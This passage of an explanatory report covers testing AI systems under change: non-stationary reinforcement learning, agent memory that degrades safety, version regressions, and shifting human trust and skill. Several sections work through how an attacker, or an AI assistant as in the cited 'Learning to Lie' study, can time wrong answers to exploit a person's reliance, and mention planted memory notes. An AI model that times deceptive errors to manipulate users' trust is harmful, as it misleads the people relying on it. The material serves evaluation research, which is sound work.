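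Something similar could happen to a robot that sets its speed by the friction it measured on its previous trip. It would be safe on a floor that stays dry and on one that stays wet. If the floor alternated between wet and dry from one trip to the next, the robot would take every wet trip at the speed for a dry floor.

Research on non-stationary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns while its surroundings change, often limits the total amount of change. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, present the first bound of this kind for the general problem. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define the variation budget for transitions over T steps as

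$$B_p=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big\|p_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)-p_t(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states. If the chance of a skid rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the chance of no skid falls by the same amount, so the change uses 0.18 of the budget. The change uses the same amount whether it happens overnight or over a year. A floor that gets wet and dries again every day uses 0.36 a day. A second budget, B_r, limits changes in the expected rewards in the same way.

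Cheung and colleagues measure the learner's loss by dynamic regret:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\rho_t^*-\mathbb{E}[r_t]\big)$$

Here ρ_t* is the best average reward per step that any policy could earn if the world stayed forever as it is at time t. Apart from constants and logarithms, their learning method keeps the average regret per step below

$$D_{\max}\,S^{2/3}\sqrt{A}\,\Big(\frac{B_r+B_p}{T}\Big)^{1/4}$$

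where S is the number of states and A the average number of actions per state. D_max limits the expected time that the quickest policy needs to get from any state to any other. The average loss per step therefore tends to zero if the total change grows more slowly than time. It does so slowly, because halving the bound on the average loss requires a sixteenfold reduction in the rate of change.

The guarantee covers a system that keeps learning from recent data, so it doesn't apply to a policy that the developer froze after the test. It also assumes that the world changes independently of the policy, and that the system can get from every state to every other. A robot that can't get up after falling down the stairs violates this last assumption. One version of the method can run without the budgets, but a tester still needs to know them to get a numerical guarantee.

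For a frozen policy, we can reuse the bound on simulator errors. If the starting states and the sensors stay the same, the failure rate of an episode with H decisions changes by at most HB_p/2. For this bound to guarantee that the failure rate of a 100-decision trip changes by no more than one percentage point, the total variation can be at most 0.0002. For the skid above, the bound is 9, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 1. The tester would learn more by testing the robot on the slippery floor.

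### Surroundings that respond to the policy

In performative reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy in use. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) gives the example of a traffic-routing policy that changes congestion.

Suppose the hospital staff gradually clear trolleys out of whichever corridor the robot uses and leave them in the other. While the robot uses corridor A, a trip through A returns 8 and a trip through B returns 5. If it switched to B for good, B would eventually return 9 and A would return 4. A tester who tries B for one day measures 5 and rejects the better route.

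Both routes are "performatively stable", meaning each is the best choice in the surroundings it creates. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes much earlier work for aiming for such policies, since they can be worse than the best available one. This can happen because stability, like ordinary regret in the example of the resentful porter, doesn't account for the surroundings that an alternative would have created.

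A single stable policy may not exist. If the staff instead left their trolleys in whichever corridor the robot used, the robot would always do better to switch corridors. Mandal therefore lets the system draw a policy at random from a mixture for each episode, and considers two standards of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would get more reward on average in the surroundings the mixture produces. Local stability weights possible improvements by how often the current policies visit each state, so a mixture can be locally stable even if gains are possible in rarely visited states.

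Mandal proves that a learning method can always approach local stability, however abruptly the surroundings respond. Global stability is sometimes impossible, even for a mixture. If the policy can change the transitions only within a limited range, the method gets close to global stability, with a remaining gap that depends on the size of the range. Mandal also proves that learning only from the episodes the system runs can't in general remove this gap. In the theory of independent change, by contrast, the average loss can shrink to zero.

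For a tester, the set of permitted disturbances now depends on the policy. The lowest return becomes

$$\min_{m\in M(\pi)}J(\pi;m)$$

and two policies need two different sets. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, study such sets for university admissions. When US colleges made test scores optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and other activities. One year's admission rule thus affected how the next year's applicants could improve their chances. In numerical experiments based partly on real admissions data, a rule that allowed for this effect did worse at first but had a lower total loss over two stages. A comparison that gave both rules the same future applicants would have missed the benefit.

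### Agents whose memory changes what they do

Many language-model agents store notes on earlier tasks and look them up later. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ordinary notes can make an agent less safe when no attacker is involved. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice stores details about a diabetic patient, then months later includes them in a reply to another patient.

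Counting an agent's violations over time doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the tasks change too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an agent on 1,867 emails from an Enron mailbox, from a period when the company was nearing collapse and the emails were becoming more sensitive. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory.

They then built up an agent's memory from a stream of office tasks and saved a copy after every 200 interactions. The agent answered the same 40 requests with each copy, and also with no memory. It could not store anything new while answering with a copy. They counted a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to the stored notes.

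In two simulated offices, the violation rate for memory designs that search widely through old notes rose to about 30–50%, while a design that favours recent notes often stayed at 10–20%. These rates overstate the risk in everyday use, because the stress test used requests that had caused violations in a pilot run. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose. Shuffling the earlier interactions did not remove the trend, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

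For agents with access to a user's files and credentials, violations also increased with memory in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another, but with only 20 test tasks, this is a difference of four tasks.

Some agents also rewrite their notes into general lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. When the model wrote lessons from the correct solutions to all 19 at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

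They also let agents manage their own memories over 400 steps of a similar task:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring the fall from the best score exaggerates it, because that score may have been partly luck. Still, two of the models ended ten points below their accuracy without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 ended above it. If GLM 5.2 had been tested only at the start and the end, memory would have seemed to make no difference.

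An attacker can also plant false notes. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes planted notes, noisy tool results and biased feedback, reports that agents become substantially less safe when they update their memories with misleading material.

### Updates that break what used to work

An update can improve the average result and still cause new failures. Suppose the old version of the robot's software completes 90 of 100 test scenarios and the new one completes 93. The new version might complete eight scenarios that the old one failed, but fail five that the old one completed. If all five involve the stairs, the hospital may prefer the old version.

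Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a new version's failure on a problem the old version got right. They compared old and new versions of small, openly available language models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each of five updates broke between 10 and 17 of those solutions, or at least 8%.

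Customers who reach a model over the internet may not know that it has changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite a 2025 report in which Anthropic described faults in its service, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests, while the interface that customers used stayed the same. Chishti and colleagues also ran a small trial, in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They take this as a sign of a silent change, but the model's answers also varied between runs, so the failure could have been due to chance.

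*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes:

$$D=\Pr_x\big[g_{\text{old}}(x)\ne g_{\text{new}}(x)\big]$$

Here g(x) is the type of outcome for request x, such as answering, declining or asking a person. In the robot example, D is 13%, although the completion rate rose by only three points. A high D isn't necessarily bad, but it shows the tester which cases to inspect. D doesn't detect when the system still answers a request but gives a worse answer, so the tester also has to score correctness.

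Chance alone can produce a high D. If a robot completes each scenario with probability 0.9, two runs of the same version will disagree on average on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of scenarios. The tester should therefore run the old version twice to see how much disagreement to expect without an update.

### When to test again

Testers can cover some changes in advance by testing the system at several ages. For braking, testing at the lowest friction is enough, because stopping distance only gets longer as friction falls. The effect of memory can rise and then fall, so testers also need copies of the system from several intermediate ages. Each copy should contain the memory itself rather than just a list of past tasks, because the same tasks can produce different lessons under a different schedule of updates.

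The operator can then keep the system within the conditions the tests covered. The robot could estimate friction each time it brakes and slow down when the estimate falls below 0.41. At a friction of 0.3, it can still stop within 0.5 m if it travels at no more than 1.7 m/s. If the estimate can be wrong by 0.05, the robot should start slowing at 0.46.

An operator could cap an agent's memory at the largest size tested. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also recommends controls on what an agent may write, keep, retrieve and delete. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the retrieved notes before the agent answers. It caught 97–98% of violations in the two simulated offices, but judging by its other scores, roughly half its alarms were false.

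Kapusta and colleagues call for "periodic or event-driven revalidation", and the braking example shows why a calendar may not be enough. Suppose friction starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.02 a month. The robot passes a test at six months, fails the requirement from the tenth month, and gets its next test at twelve. For the hospital robot, reasonable triggers for an earlier test would be:

- a change to the software, the sensors or the wheels
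- a friction estimate close to the tested limit
- a new floor, a new route or a rearranged corridor
- a fall, or a clear rise in sudden stops

An agent's operator could add a new model version, a new tool and a larger memory than any tested copy had. The provider may also change the model without notice, so the operator should run a small fixed set of tests on a schedule.

*RADE* recommends running two sets of tests after an update. One is a permanent regression set, which checks that old abilities still work, and the other is a fresh set drawn from changed conditions. The fresh set matters because developers may tune a system to familiar tests, as with the Go programs that learned to beat old attackers. Chishti and colleagues suggest a separate pass mark for each type of risk, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. Their example requires a pass rate above 95% for database code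 and no security violations. By the 3/n bound, though, 100 tests without a violation support only the claim that the violation rate is below about 3%.

Tests before release can't fully reveal how the surroundings will respond to a new policy. The hospital could introduce the new version on one ward, wait for the staff and trolleys to settle into a new pattern, and compare that ward with a similar one that kept the old version.

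### Choosing which tests to repeat

Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that repeating every test after every change would cost too much. Some tests can be skipped, depending on what changed. Worn wheels require new braking tests but not a new check of how the policy reads signs. A software update requires a new check of sign reading, but it requires new braking tests only if it also changes the commands to the brakes.

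For some updates, the tester can identify exactly which simulated episodes need repeating. Suppose the policy is deterministic and has no memory, and the simulator can reproduce the same disturbances. The tester feeds the recorded observations from each old episode to the new policy. If the new policy chooses the same action every time, the episode would unfold identically, because each unchanged action leads to the same next observation. Only episodes with a changed action need to run again, starting from the first change. If 400 of 10,000 episodes contain a changed action, the tester can skip the other 9,600.

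This doesn't work for a language model that varies its answers at random, so the tester has to estimate which cases are likely to break. Sheng and Lu compared several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how much its output probabilities differ from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences between versions helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. No sign was best for every update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without extended reasoning, so these patterns may not apply to larger systems.

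A tester can use such signs to decide which cases to run first, but every round should include the cases that check for severe failures, whatever their predicted risk. The tester can then run a random sample of the skipped cases. If 300 of them show no new failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the update broke fewer than 1% of the skipped cases. If the sample does contain a new failure, the tester should run more of the skipped cases before release.

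The operator can also reduce the number of changes that need testing, for example by keeping one model version for several months or by restoring an agent's memory to a tested copy every night. However, the provider may withdraw the old model version, and restoring the memory erases what the agent learned during the day.

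## People whose trust and skill change as they work with a machine

A person who works with an AI agent is a stateful partner, which means that their next response depends on their history with the machine as well as on what it is doing now. For example, a hospital robot's supervisor remembers last week's near miss at the stairs and the two hundred uneventful trips before it, and both affect whether she looks at the screen. An operator can restore the robot's memory to a tested copy every night, but can't do the same with the supervisor's.

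A supervisor's past experience with a robot can change the accident rate even if the robot stays the same. Suppose the robot makes a dangerous turn on one trip in 100, which causes an accident unless the supervisor is watching and stops it. In her first month she watches 95% of trips, so one trip in 2,000 ends in an accident. A year later she watches half of them, and the rate rises to one in 200.

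### Trust, reliance, mental model and skill

Working with a machine can change at least four things about a person:

| What changes | What it is | How a tester can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: how dependable she believes the robot to be | Ask her for a rating |
| Reliance | Behaviour: how far she acts on its output without checking | Count the trips that she doesn't watch |
| Mental model | Her beliefs about when and where the robot fails | Ask her to predict which trips will go wrong |
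| Unaided skill | How well she does the task without the machine | Have her steer with the automatic system off |

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) credits de Fine Licht and Brülde with distinguishing reliance, which an observer can see, from trust, which is a subjective belief. It also notes that early studies of AI-assisted decisions measured trust by observing reliance. This can mislead, because either can change while the other stays the same.

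Suppose the hospital gives the supervisor a second robot to watch, and she looks at the first one half as often, although her opinion of it hasn't changed. Researchers who inferred trust from reliance would conclude that she trusts it more. If she then reads about an accident with a robot of the same model at another hospital, her trust may fall, but she still has two robots to watch and can't check either more often.

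Her mental model changes when a colleague tells her that the robot has trouble with glass doors, not with wet floors as she had thought. She moves her checks from wet floors to glass doors, but she watches as many trips as before and would give the robot the same rating. After a year without touching the controls, she might also need four seconds to stop the robot instead of two. At 2 m/s, the robot travels four metres further in those extra two seconds. Her ratings and watching habits would not show that she had become slower, and she may not know it herself.

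### A rule for reliance

*Position*, the paper on human factors that describes users revising their reliance after each success or failure, turns this idea into a formula. Let r_t be the person's reliance before task t, and d_t the score that she gives the machine's performance on that task. Then

$$r_{t+1}=\alpha\,r_t+(1-\alpha)\,d_t$$

The weight α sets how much the past counts. The person accepts the machine's answer if reliance is at or above a threshold, and otherwise decides alone. The full rule also includes her self-confidence, the risk and complexity of the task, and time pressure, but the paper's mathematical analysis leaves these out.

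With a weight of 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 and a starting reliance of 0.8, a failure scored 0.3 lowers reliance to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, which is below the threshold, so the person decides the next task alone. If she sees that the machine got that task right and scores it 0.9, her reliance rises to 0.725, and she accepts its next answer.

An attacker who can make the machine fail twice should therefore leave a gap between the failures. In the table, every answer that he leaves alone scores 0.9:

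| Task | Reliance if he attacks tasks 1 and 2 | Result | Reliance if he attacks tasks 1 and 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Accepts the wrong answer | 0.80 | Accepts the wrong answer |
| 2 | 0.55 | Decides alone, attack wasted | 0.55 | Decides alone |
| 3 | 0.43 | Decides alone | 0.73 | Accepts the wrong answer |
| 4 | 0.66 | Decides alone | 0.51 | Decides alone |
| 5 | 0.78 | Accepts the answer | 0.71 | Accepts the answer |

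An attack that makes the machine fail twice causes one bad decision if the failures are consecutive, but two bad decisions if a success separates them. A classifier test would score both attacks the same because the machine is wrong on two of five tasks in each.

Which attack works better depends on the attacker's goal. If the machine makes better decisions than the person, he may want her to stop using it. Two failures in a row then work better, because she decides three of the five tasks alone instead of two. Lu, Li and colleagues study an attacker who aims to reduce people's trust in a model and their reliance on it in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*.

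A tester can find the worst timing for any such rule with the same backward calculation used to find the best moment for the intruder's one false report. The tester only has to add the person's reliance to the attacker's state.

### What the simulation found

*Position* compares several plans of attack by formula. In the simulation that follows, the person is right on 90% of tasks and the machine on 80%, and there are ten tasks. If we put these numbers into the formulas and assume that every attack the person accepts produces an error, the plans compare as follows:

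| Tasks attacked | Share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| First | 19% |
| Last | 28% |
| First two | 19% |
| Last two | 27% |
| First and last | 29–35% |

The team performs slightly better when the first task is attacked than when none is. The person gets one task wrong, then abandons the machine and makes the other nine decisions herself, with half the machine's error rate. For the same reason, attacking the last two tasks does less harm than attacking only the last one. These results depend on the person being more accurate than the machine. If the machine were more accurate, driving her away from it early would do more harm.

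The range in the last row reflects how soon the person returns to the machine. The formula for a single attack on the first task assumes she never returns, even though she sees the same run of good answers afterwards. If she returned after one task, as she can in the most harmful version of the last plan, the share of wrong decisions in the second row would be 27% instead of 19%.

The researchers then simulated up to ten attacks on the ten tasks. Making two attacks did the most harm. With more than two, both the median and the highest harm levelled off or fell, because the simulated person had stopped using the machine. Among the plans with two attacks, the most harmful had one at the start and one at the end. Varying the machine's accuracy changed the most harmful number of attacks only slightly. The person's accuracy affected the total harm more than the machine's did.

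No people took part in the simulation. The researchers programmed the simulated person to follow the rule, so the finding that two attacks do the most harm is a consequence of the rule and its settings. An experiment would have to test whether the finding holds for real users.

### Whether the published numbers fit the rule

The simulation's settings also conflict with the mathematical analysis. The simulation uses a large weight on history, 0.8, while the analysis assumes a small one on the ground that this is closer to how most people behave.

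The difference matters for the main claim. With a weight of 0.8, a failure scored 0.3 lowers reliance only from 0.80 to 0.70, which still meets the threshold. The person therefore accepts the next answer too, so a second attack immediately after the first also succeeds. Two failures in a row then cause as many bad decisions as two spaced apart.

The scoring is harder to reconcile with the results. According to the description, the score is random, between 0 and 0.3 if the person doesn't trust the machine and overrides it, and between 0.7 and 1 otherwise. The score depends on whether she trusted the machine, not on whether an attack took place. Someone whose reliance starts at 0.8 gives only scores of 0.7 or more, so her reliance, which is an average, can't fall below 0.7. She would accept every answer, and each additional attack, up to ten, would do more harm. If her reliance did fall below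 the threshold, she would give scores of at most 0.3 whenever she overrode the machine, and those scores could never raise her reliance back above the threshold.

For its closer look at two attacks, *Position* uses fixed scores of 0.3 for an attacked task and 0.7 for any other. These scores do depend on the attack, but they still can't restore lost trust, because averaging a reliance below 0.7 with scores of 0.7 brings it closer to the threshold without ever reaching it. An attack on the first task lowers reliance to exactly 0.70, where it stays until the last task. Attacking the first and last tasks is therefore effective, but only because the person never stopped relying on the machine, not because she lost trust and regained it, as *Position* says.

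The gap might come from the terms for self-confidence, risk, complexity and time pressure, since the simulation settings don't list values for them. The printed description may also differ from the program that produced the results. Until someone reruns the simulation with complete settings, the maximum at two attacks is weak evidence even about the rule.

### Trust after early and late errors

A weighted average makes recent events count most. After ten tasks at a weight of 0.5, the score on the first task supplies only 0.1% of the person's reliance. Other models of trust treat time differently. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, adapted one in which trust depends on the numbers of successes and failures, n_s and n_f, and on how sensitive the person is to each, w_s and w_f. The average level of trust is

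$$\frac{1+w_s n_s}{2+w_s n_s+w_f n_f}$$

The result of this formula doesn't depend on the order of events. If both sensitivities are 1, eight successes and two failures give 9/12 = 0.75, whether the failures came first or last. Under the weighted average with the earlier settings, the same ten results leave reliance at about 0.90 if the failures came first and 0.45 if they came last. A tester therefore has reason to vary the timing of errors under the weighted average but not under this formula.

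Musaffar and colleagues tested their models on 75 students in 25 teams of three. Each team played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In every round, the players divided influence points among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The players gave fewer points to the assistant's choice as they saw it fail more often. But the formula above predicted the split less accurately than always assuming equal shares. A neural network that used results from the last five rounds predicted best. This fits the idea that recent events matter most, though the network could also pick up other patterns that the formula leaves out.

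The same experiment included an attack that timed wrong answers according to the team's trust in the assistant. For ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the other 15, a program chose when the assistant should give a wrong answer, weighing the damage against the influence the assistant would lose. For each wrong answer, the assistant backed the one given by the player with the best record. Musaffar and colleagues report that this harmed the teams, but they compared each team's scores with its own earlier rounds, so the result can't separate the effect of the timing from the effect of the wrong answers.

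One experiment found that people's trust in an AI's answer barely depended on whether its previous answer had been right. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 questions in random order, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong but came with persuasive explanations. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. On average, they rated right answers 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. Whether the previous answer had been right made a difference of 0.01 points, well within chance.

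Trust declined slowly, by 0.005 points per task, or about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale over the whole session. Tiredness or boredom could also produce a decline of this size. The experiment had no comparison group that received mostly right answers, since three quarters of the answers were wrong for everyone.

Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell from 4.1 after one detected attack to about 2.0 after ten in a row. However, they counted an attack as detected if the participant had given it a trust score of 3 or less. Someone who gives low scores to everything will produce long runs of "detected" attacks followed by another low score, even if their trust doesn't change during the session.

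These findings don't refute the reliance rule, because participants apparently never learned which answers were right. A wrong answer could lower their trust only if they noticed the error themselves. The hospital supervisor, by contrast, sees the robot stop in front of a wall. Participants also rated only their trust, so the experiment provides little evidence about reliance.

First impressions may last longer than the weighted average predicts. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites an experiment in which people checked whether a kitchen was following its rules. Those who first saw a correct suggestion from the AI relied on it more afterwards than those who first saw an incorrect one, and showed more automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Neither model above would predict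 this over a long session, because one gives the first answer almost no weight by the end and the other weights all answers equally.

All these rules assume that the person knows which machine failed and when. Parakh and Feigh studied what happens when the person doesn't know. In their naval battle game, one AI adviser recommends how many aircraft should defend and another how many should attack. The player sees the final result only after up to seven minutes of decisions. The 26 participants changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but they often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the loss. They tended to blame one of the advisers, and their changes had little to do with the real cause. This suggests that a hospital supervisor who learns of late deliveries at the end of her shift might blame the robot's steering for a delay the lift caused, and then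 change how much she relies on the robot for a reason unrelated to how well it steers.

The sample was small, and everyone in it played video games. The poorly trained advisers appeared only in the easy games and the well-trained ones only in the harder games, so it is hard to separate the players' response to bad advice from their response to difficulty.

A tester can estimate how trust changes from people's decisions instead of choosing a rule in advance. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, treat trust as a hidden state that changes over time and estimate it from whether the person accepts or rejects advice. On data from experiments with people, their model predicted reliance better than the alternatives they tried. The model also lets the stakes of a decision affect how trust changes, which isn't possible with a single value of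 α for every task.

### Updates that break a person's expectations

A person who has learned sensibly from experience when to trust an AI system can still misjudge it after an update, because her experience is with the old version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor keeps trusting it where she shouldn't.

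One experiment tested this with paid online workers playing a game. An AI called Marvin labels each object as defective or not, and the worker can accept the label or spend extra time to get a perfect answer. Accepting a right label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and getting the perfect answer earns nothing. At first Marvin is right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earns nothing on average. To make money, workers have to learn where Marvin makes mistakes, for example on blue squares. The game assigns the true labels at random, so workers can't get better at judging the objects on their own.

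Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% after 75 of the 150 objects. One group of workers received a compatible update, which introduced no new kinds of error. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares before, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Another group received an incompatible update, which moved the errors to new kinds of object. Workers with the compatible update earned more than workers with no update, but those with the incompatible update earned less, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

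The effect on a worker's pay can be large. A worker who knows exactly where the old version fails accepts the other 80% of answers and earns 3.2 cents per object on average. Suppose she keeps accepting the same answers after the update, and the new version's errors, which affect 15% of objects, all fall among them. She now earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. If she learned the new error pattern perfectly, she would earn 3.4 cents. The better machine could therefore raise her pay by 0.2 cents per object or lower it by 3 cents.

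Bansal and colleagues made the error pattern equally complex in the compatible and incompatible updates, so complexity doesn't explain the difference between those two groups. Performance settled again after the disruption, which suggests that the workers relearned. They could do this because the game showed them the result after every object. A doctor who finds out weeks later whether a patient came back would take much longer to relearn.

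To measure the problem before release, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

The robot software that broke five of 90 completed scenarios has a compatibility score of 85/90, or 94%. Bansal and colleagues found far lower scores on three prediction tasks (whether a convict will reoffend, a patient will die in hospital or a borrower will default). For each task, they trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The second model was better on every task, but its compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. These scores may be lower than a developer would normally see, because this increase in training data is larger than in most updates.

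They also describe a narrower kind of compatibility, which counts only the cases where the person trusts the machine. If the robot's new failures all occur at the stairs and the supervisor always watches the stairs, the update is compatible with her habits, even though its score is below 100%. If they occur in a corridor that she stopped watching months ago, the same number of failures is much more dangerous. A tester can't distinguish between these situations from a list of negative flips, the cases an update breaks, without also knowing where the person relies on the machine.

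Developers can reduce the number of new errors by adding a penalty during training for mistakes on examples that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a large one lowered accuracy noticeably.

### Unaided skill after working with AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

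*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four centres in Poland that introduced such software. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors did 1,443 of these unaided examinations, and the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

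The drop could have other explanations. The study had no group of doctors who went without the software over the same period, so a seasonal pattern or another change over time could have lowered the rate. Doctors may also have used the software for the patients most likely to have adenomas, in which case the unaided examinations would find fewer even if nobody had lost any skill. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower odds of detection after the introduction (an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 means no change), but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

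A newer trial in Norway followed the same doctors for longer and found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recorded 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 mm or more:

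| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level when the analysis adjusted for differences such as the patients' ages.

This result doesn't rule out skill loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio after removal runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the removal.

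The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors still used the software routinely but worked without it on some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had lost access to it altogether. Doctors who expect to have the software back soon may search less carefully without it than doctors who know it is gone, so the Polish result could reflect a change in effort as well as in skill. The outcomes differ too, because not every polyp is an adenoma.

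Learning with a machine from the start may have a different effect from adding one later. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better in independent work than doctors who had trained without it. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teachers could explain the result.

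## How to test a human-machine team

A hospital might reason that its delivery robot passed its tests and the supervisor passed hers, so the two of them together must be safe. This inference fails because an accident requires the robot to err and the supervisor to miss the error on the same occasion:

$$P(\text{accident})=P(\text{robot errs})\times P(\text{supervisor misses it}\mid\text{robot errs})$$

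Suppose again that the robot makes a dangerous turn on one trip in 100, and that the supervisor catches 90% of the staged errors in her training course. If she also misses only 10% of the robot's real errors, there will be one accident in 1,000 trips. But suppose those errors all happen at glass doors, where reflections confuse the robot's camera and also make her screen hard to read. If she catches only 40% of errors there, the rate is six in 1,000. Both test results were accurate, but the staged errors were easier to catch than the robot's real ones.

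Her catch rate also depends on how long she has worked with the robot, because her skill and her reliance on the robot change over time. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) therefore warn that nobody can predict a team's performance just by knowing its members, in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing for the US Department of Defense.

### Teams that do worse than their better member

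*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reported each comparison as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

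Two of the experiments show how this happens. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. A tester who compared the team only with unaided people would report a gain of 14 points and miss that the AI did better alone. In the other experiment, which used the same design with bird photographs, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the team 90%.

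If the person and the AI made errors independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the photographs. The team scores lower than this when the person picks the wrong one of the two answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, teams did better than either member alone when the person was the stronger one (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

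The evidence for an overall loss has some weaknesses. The baseline is the higher of the two members' scores in each experiment, so chance tends to inflate it when the two perform similarly. The overall effect also disappeared in an analysis limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

But a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the loss again. AI agents searched for experiments involving generative AI and extracted the results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better member alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better member also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments never measured the AI alone. A tester who wants to know whether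 a team beats its better member has to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the team.

A lower average doesn't prove that the hospital should remove its supervisor, because she might slow many ordinary deliveries and still prevent the few falls that matter most.

Most of these experiments were also short. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session with 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right, so the published averages mostly describe people who are new to the AI. Only ten of the papers included feedback, and only three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed over the trials. When the AI explained its answers, teams tended to beat their better member if people got feedback (g = 0.30, though the interval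 includes zero) and did worse than that member if they didn't (g = −0.31). No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain this result.

### The same members in a different arrangement

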